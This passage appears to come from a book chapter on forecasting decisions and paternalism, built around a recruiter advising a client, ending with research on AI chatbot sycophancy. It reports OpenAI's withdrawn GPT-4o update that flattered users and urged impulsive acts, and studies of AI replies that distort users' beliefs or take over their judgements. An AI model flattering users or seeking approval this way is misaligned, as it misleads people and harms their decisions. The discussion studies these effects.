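The recruiter should therefore describe at least one way the move could go badly and say how likely he thinks it is. He should also say how likely a frightening outcome is, because a film of one lonely expatriate crying in a supermarket could put her off for good, even if only one person in twenty feels like that.

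A description of a possible future can mislead by what it leaves out, even when every detail is true and probable. If a recruiter shows a candidate only the mountains, cafés and grateful boss awaiting her in a new city, he influences what she thinks about when she decides. He should describe staying at home in equal detail, including the good evenings and the dull days. Otherwise she will compare a vivid new life with a vague impression of her current one. If possible, she should spend two ordinary weeks in the city, going to the office at rush hour and cooking for herself, because people predict the near future better than they predict a dramatic change.

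### Recognising a bad forecast

A forecast is suspect if it includes nothing dull or unpleasant, or if it includes only what would be different. The students made the second mistake when they thought about buildings and forgot their roommates. The client will still have to sleep, shop and answer emails abroad, and these will take up more of her week than her time in the mountains.

The recruiter should doubt his prediction if it changes with the candidate's mood, or if he can't say whose experience it rests on. If everyone he consulted is still abroad and happy, he has probably missed the people who came back. If he has assumed that staying would leave her life exactly as it is, he has predicted only one of the two options. He should also ask a colleague with no commission at stake to make a separate estimate if he earns his own only when she goes.

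A bad forecast is as easy to miss in numbers as in words. If a small and equally reasonable change to a weight turns a gain of 0.1 into a loss, the adviser should tell the woman he is advising that the estimate doesn't favour either option. If he has put every probability at 90%, he may be describing his confidence in the plan rather than what usually happens. If the forecast says only that she will "flourish", no result could prove it wrong. He could instead write that there is a 60% chance that by next March she will know someone she can ring on a Sunday, and then ask her in March whether she does.

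## When to follow, question or refuse a request

Suppose the recruiter's client asks him to accept the job abroad for her today, but he thinks she will probably be lonely there and come home within a year. He can do as she asks or interfere with her decision, and the more he interferes, the better his reason has to be.

### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined an official who sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn the man, the official may seize him and turn him back. Mill thought this would not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is only risky, the official should warn the man and then let him cross, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for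 children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The man wants to get across and wrongly believes that the bridge will hold. By stopping him, the official corrects the effect of a false belief and leaves the man's aim alone. But if the man knew the danger and wanted to cross because his daughter was stranded on the other side, an official who stopped him would be replacing the man's aim with his own.

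If the client thinks she can take her dog but the quarantine rules forbid it, the recruiter should tell her. But if she knows everything he knows and cares more about work and less about company than he would, he has no belief to correct. Many disagreements fall between these two cases. She may accept that a third of the people in such posts leave within a year but feel sure that she won't. She could be wrong, but repeating the figure won't change her mind, and he can't show that she is mistaken about herself.

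### From complying to overriding

The table lists the recruiter's options, roughly in order of how much they interfere.

| Response | What the recruiter does | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Accepts the job for her | She probably knows her own life better than he does |
| Inform, then comply | Tells her about the quarantine rules, then accepts | She can correct a mistake and still make the decision |
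| Propose another goal | Suggests a similar job nearer home | It may serve the aim behind her request better |
| Suggest a reversible trial | Suggests going for five months while her old job is open | She can learn what no forecast could tell her |
| Delay | Asks her to sleep on it | She may be angry, tired or in a hurry |
| Decline | Says he won't arrange it, and that she can apply without him | He needn't take part in something he thinks will harm her |
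| Override | Tells the firm she has withdrawn | He might prevent a serious harm that she would not have chosen |

Any of the milder responses can turn into a stronger one. A recruiter who mentions the quarantine rules once is informing his client, but if he brings them up every day until she gives in, he is pressuring her. If the offer expires tonight, asking her to wait until tomorrow amounts to refusing it for her. A trial may also be less reversible than it looks, since in five months she could fall in love or lose her flat.

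Declining a request interferes more with a person's choice when fewer others could help. The client can quickly find another recruiter, but a patient in a remote valley may have only one doctor. Whoever declines should say so openly and early enough for the person to go elsewhere. A recruiter who promises to send the client's acceptance and then withholds it has both overridden her and lied to her.

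### How sure a prescriber has to be

Suppose that overriding the client would gain her *G* if the recruiter is right about the job and cost her *L* if he is wrong. If his probability of being right is *p*, the expected gain from overriding is:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive only when:

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*)

If *L* is three times *G*, he has to be more than 75% sure:

3*G*/(3*G* + *G*) = 0.75

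That standard is hard to meet. In the studies described earlier, relatives correctly predicted what patients would want 68% of the time. A prescriber who was right that often would do more harm than good by overriding patients' requests.

*L* is often larger than *G* because the client loses more than the job if the recruiter is wrong. She will stop trusting him and may stop telling him what she wants, which will make his later advice worse. She also loses control over an important part of her life. Most people want that control for its own sake, so on a preference account losing it is a harm in itself. She also misses practice in making decisions, which people learn by doing.

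She may resent being overruled even if he is right. Suppose this costs her *c* in either case. He then gains her only *G* − *c* if he is right and costs her *L* + *c* if he is wrong, so the threshold rises to:

(*L* + *c*)/(*L* + *G*)

With *G* at 10, *L* at 30 and *c* at 4, he has to be 85% sure. If *c* is as large as *G*, no degree of confidence is enough.

So far the calculation has compared overriding only with doing nothing. Leave *c* aside, and suppose that persuading her to wait a week would gain her 6 if he is right, because she might reconsider, and cost her 4 if he is wrong. If he is 80% sure, the expected gains are:

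Overriding: 0.8(10) − 0.2(30) = 2

Waiting: 0.8(6) − 0.2(4) = 4

Waiting is better, even though he is sure enough to pass the original test. Overriding is better only when he is more than about 87% sure. A prescriber should therefore look for a milder response before asking whether the strongest one is justified.

The formula also explains why some interference is easy to accept. If a feverish patient doesn't know where he is and tries to walk out of hospital in the snow, keeping him inside for an hour could save his life, and he would lose little. With *G* at 100 and *L* at 5, the threshold is below 5%. But the prescriber chooses all these numbers herself, and people who are eager to intervene tend to be too sure they are right and to underestimate what the other person would lose.

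### Objections to doing the sum at all

Some philosophers think that no such sum could justify overriding a competent adult for her own good. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg compared a person's authority over her own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. A neighbouring country that sent in its army for an afternoon to repair a dangerous road would violate that sovereignty, however good the repairs were. On this view, including autonomy in *L* misunderstands autonomy, because a large enough benefit could then outweigh it.

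Feinberg did allow people to interfere with choices that are not really voluntary, such as those made in ignorance or delirium, and to interfere briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary. This is usually called soft paternalism, and it covers Mill's bridge example. Hard paternalism overrides choices that are informed and voluntary. Sarah Conly defends some of it in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that people are often so bad at choosing the means to their own ends that the law should sometimes choose for them, for instance by banning cigarettes.

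Conly's argument is most persuasive for laws about common mistakes, where a legislator can know that most people share an aim and most of them pursue it badly. The recruiter is dealing with one woman, who may be an exception, and he can talk to her. The two sides will rarely disagree in practice about cases like hers, because the recruiter can seldom be sure enough to pass the threshold.

They are more likely to disagree about an adult Jehovah's Witness who calmly refuses a blood transfusion. His doctors may be almost certain it would save his life, so *G* seems very large. A preference theorist should hesitate before accepting that figure, since keeping his faith may matter more to him than living. But even if the doctors could show that he would be better off with the blood, Feinberg would say the decision was his.

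### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed arranging choices so as to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", an approach they called libertarian paternalism. A nudge predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. They argued that someone has to decide what happens to employees who never fill in a form, so it may as well be something that would help them.

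Retirement saving is their best-known example. Automatic enrolment greatly increased membership at the companies described earlier, but a default can also keep contributions low. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company where the default contribution was 3% of pay, and most automatically enrolled employees stayed at that rate. Some would probably have saved more if they had been required to choose a rate.

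Later research found smaller effects over the long run. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, James Choi and colleagues (2024) examined nine American plans and accounted for the many employees who leave their jobs and withdraw their savings. They estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income, and that automatically increasing contributions each year adds only another 0.3%, partly because many employees opt out of the increases.

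Some of the extra pension savings also come from borrowing. A 2024 study of small British employers, by a team that included Choi, found that each month of automatic enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average employee's pension savings and £7 to their unsecured debt. The employees also defaulted on slightly fewer loans, so most were probably not in financial trouble. Automatic enrolment still increased their savings overall, but by less than the amount added to their pensions.

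Few people opt out, but this doesn't show that they judge themselves better off, since someone who would never have got round to joining may not get round to leaving either. To apply Thaler and Sunstein's standard, an employer would have to ask its employees whether they think they are better off.

Robert Sugden objects that asking them may not settle the matter. An employee may be glad of her pension when she reads about poverty in old age and resent it when her boiler breaks down. If her judgement depends on how and when someone asks, the standard doesn't determine which judgement counts. Whoever designs the scheme has to choose one, and can then present that choice as hers. The objection extends his doubts, described earlier, about whether people have consistent preferences beneath their mistakes.

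Sunstein replied in 2018 by distinguishing several kinds of nudge. Some help people do what they clearly want, as a satnav does. Others help people who recognise that they lack self-control. He conceded that the standard may not give a single answer in the remaining cases, where people would be content with more than one outcome or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer.

In his reply, Sugden asked for better evidence that people regard their lapses as failures and want help with them. Someone who plans to skip dessert and then orders it may have changed her mind. Sugden would rather give people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. This protects the employee from a planner with firm views about her future, but her employer still has to decide how to treat people who never return the form. Making everyone answer yes or no, as one firm in the earlier studies did,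 is a reasonable compromise when the choice is easy to understand.

### What people value and what a role requires

In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argue that governments should promote people's well-being as those people themselves conceive of it, whichever theory of well-being is true. They call this pragmatic subjectivism. An official could believe that knowledge is good for everyone and still accept that she should not impose it on people who care more about their families.

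Haybron and Tiberius focus on what people value rather than everything they prefer, because many preferences are passing or trivial. The employee may value security in old age even on the day her boiler breaks, so the official can sometimes go by her values when her preferences change. But she may also value being free of debt, and the official still has to decide how much of one she would give up for the other.

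In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that an AI system serves someone well if it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible. Preferences change over time and across contexts, and it is unclear what satisfying them would mean when they conflict. The researchers argue that a system built for a narrow task should instead meet standards suited to that task, and that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They want everyone with a stake in these standards to help negotiate them.

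Human professions work roughly like this. A good recruiter checks that his client has understood the contract, tells her about his commission and keeps her confidences. He does these things because they are part of his job, without working out whether she would want each of them. His role also limits what he may do for her good. He probably shouldn't tell her that she is running away from a divorce, though a close friend might.

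But role-based norms can be bad. For a long time, many doctors thought their role included hiding a fatal diagnosis from the patient. This is a reason to include patients when setting the norms, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, though people who disagree about what is good for a patient may also disagree about what makes a good doctor.

A person can also choose how much she wants to be challenged. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose letting users pick a role for an AI system. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. The system would have to give reasons when it disagreed, and the user could always overrule it. The recruiter could ask his client at their first meeting which role she wants him to take. If she asks him to argue with her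 whenever he thinks she is making a mistake, he can object to the job abroad without being presumptuous. But by the time the offer arrives she may just want him to do what she asks, so he should check again then.

### Checking the decision afterwards

A year later, the recruiter can ask his client whether she regrets her decision. To allow for bad luck, he should ask whether she would make the same choice again knowing only what she knew then. A lack of regret is weak evidence that she chose well, because pursuing a goal can lead someone to approve of it. It is also weak evidence if he talked her out of going, because she may thank him for years without learning what she missed.

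Repeated choice is better evidence of what is good for someone when they have to actively choose each time. If the client renews her contract when she has another good offer, that suggests the job suits her, but an automatic renewal is very weak evidence of this.

The recruiter should also compare the forecast he wrote down for each client with what happened. If he told 20 people that they had a 60% chance of making a close friend within a year, about 12 should have made one. If only 5 did, his forecasts are too high, and he should trust his next estimate of *p* less.

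Finally, he can give his notes to a colleague who has no stake in the case and ask what she would have advised. She should read them before she learns how things turned out, because a bad result makes almost any decision look careless.

All these checks take time, so it is tempting to rely on whether people are pleased straight away. Anderson and colleagues describe this problem in training AI systems. Developers can easily collect approval after every answer, but regret or progress towards a goal may take months to appear, and by then it is hard to tell which conversation caused it.

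### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how it released an overly flattering update. OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on several measures, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.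 Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The testers' unease turned out to be a better guide than the users' approval. But we can't tell from one case how often approval misleads, or whether flattery changes what people do afterwards.

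Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, they assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a chatbot that took their side or one that didn't. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that people rated the quality of flattering replies about 9% higher.

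Nobody checked who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some people may have been right to feel more confident. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and the effects were larger. The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised.

Researchers at Anthropic used AI to classify 1.5 million real conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, take over her value judgements, or lead her to act against her own values. Anthropic's summary puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations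 about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was lower than average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs. Some users, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still received a higher share than average, presumably because those users hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false.

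Users' regret was therefore evidence of some harm that wasn't apparent from their approval, but not of the harm done by false beliefs, which needs an independent check. The ratings are imperfect evidence because only some users leave them and each covers a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't tell how the same people would have rated a less compliant answer. People often have good reason to ask for a draft or a direct opinion, so many of the flagged conversations may have done no harm.

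They also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts inviting an AI to take over the user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. The answers it picked took over the user's judgement about as often as answers chosen at random. In this test, training on preferences didn't make the problem much worse, but it didn't correct it.

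After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if users seemed to like the model. In October 2025, it added safety tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research institutions designed and carried out their own studies of how people use Claude, a step towards the kind of independent judgement that the recruiter gets from his colleague.

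Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude flattered the user in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. It did so in 18% of conversations where the user argued with it, compared with 9% where the user didn't. Anthropic used these patterns to write practice conversations for training new models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, flattered people about their relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The test was hard because each model had to continue a real conversation in which an earlier version had already flattered the user. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, since other things changed between the two models.

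Another AI model graded the answers, so the results describe only what Claude wrote. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did next, and suggests interviewing them some time after they receive advice.
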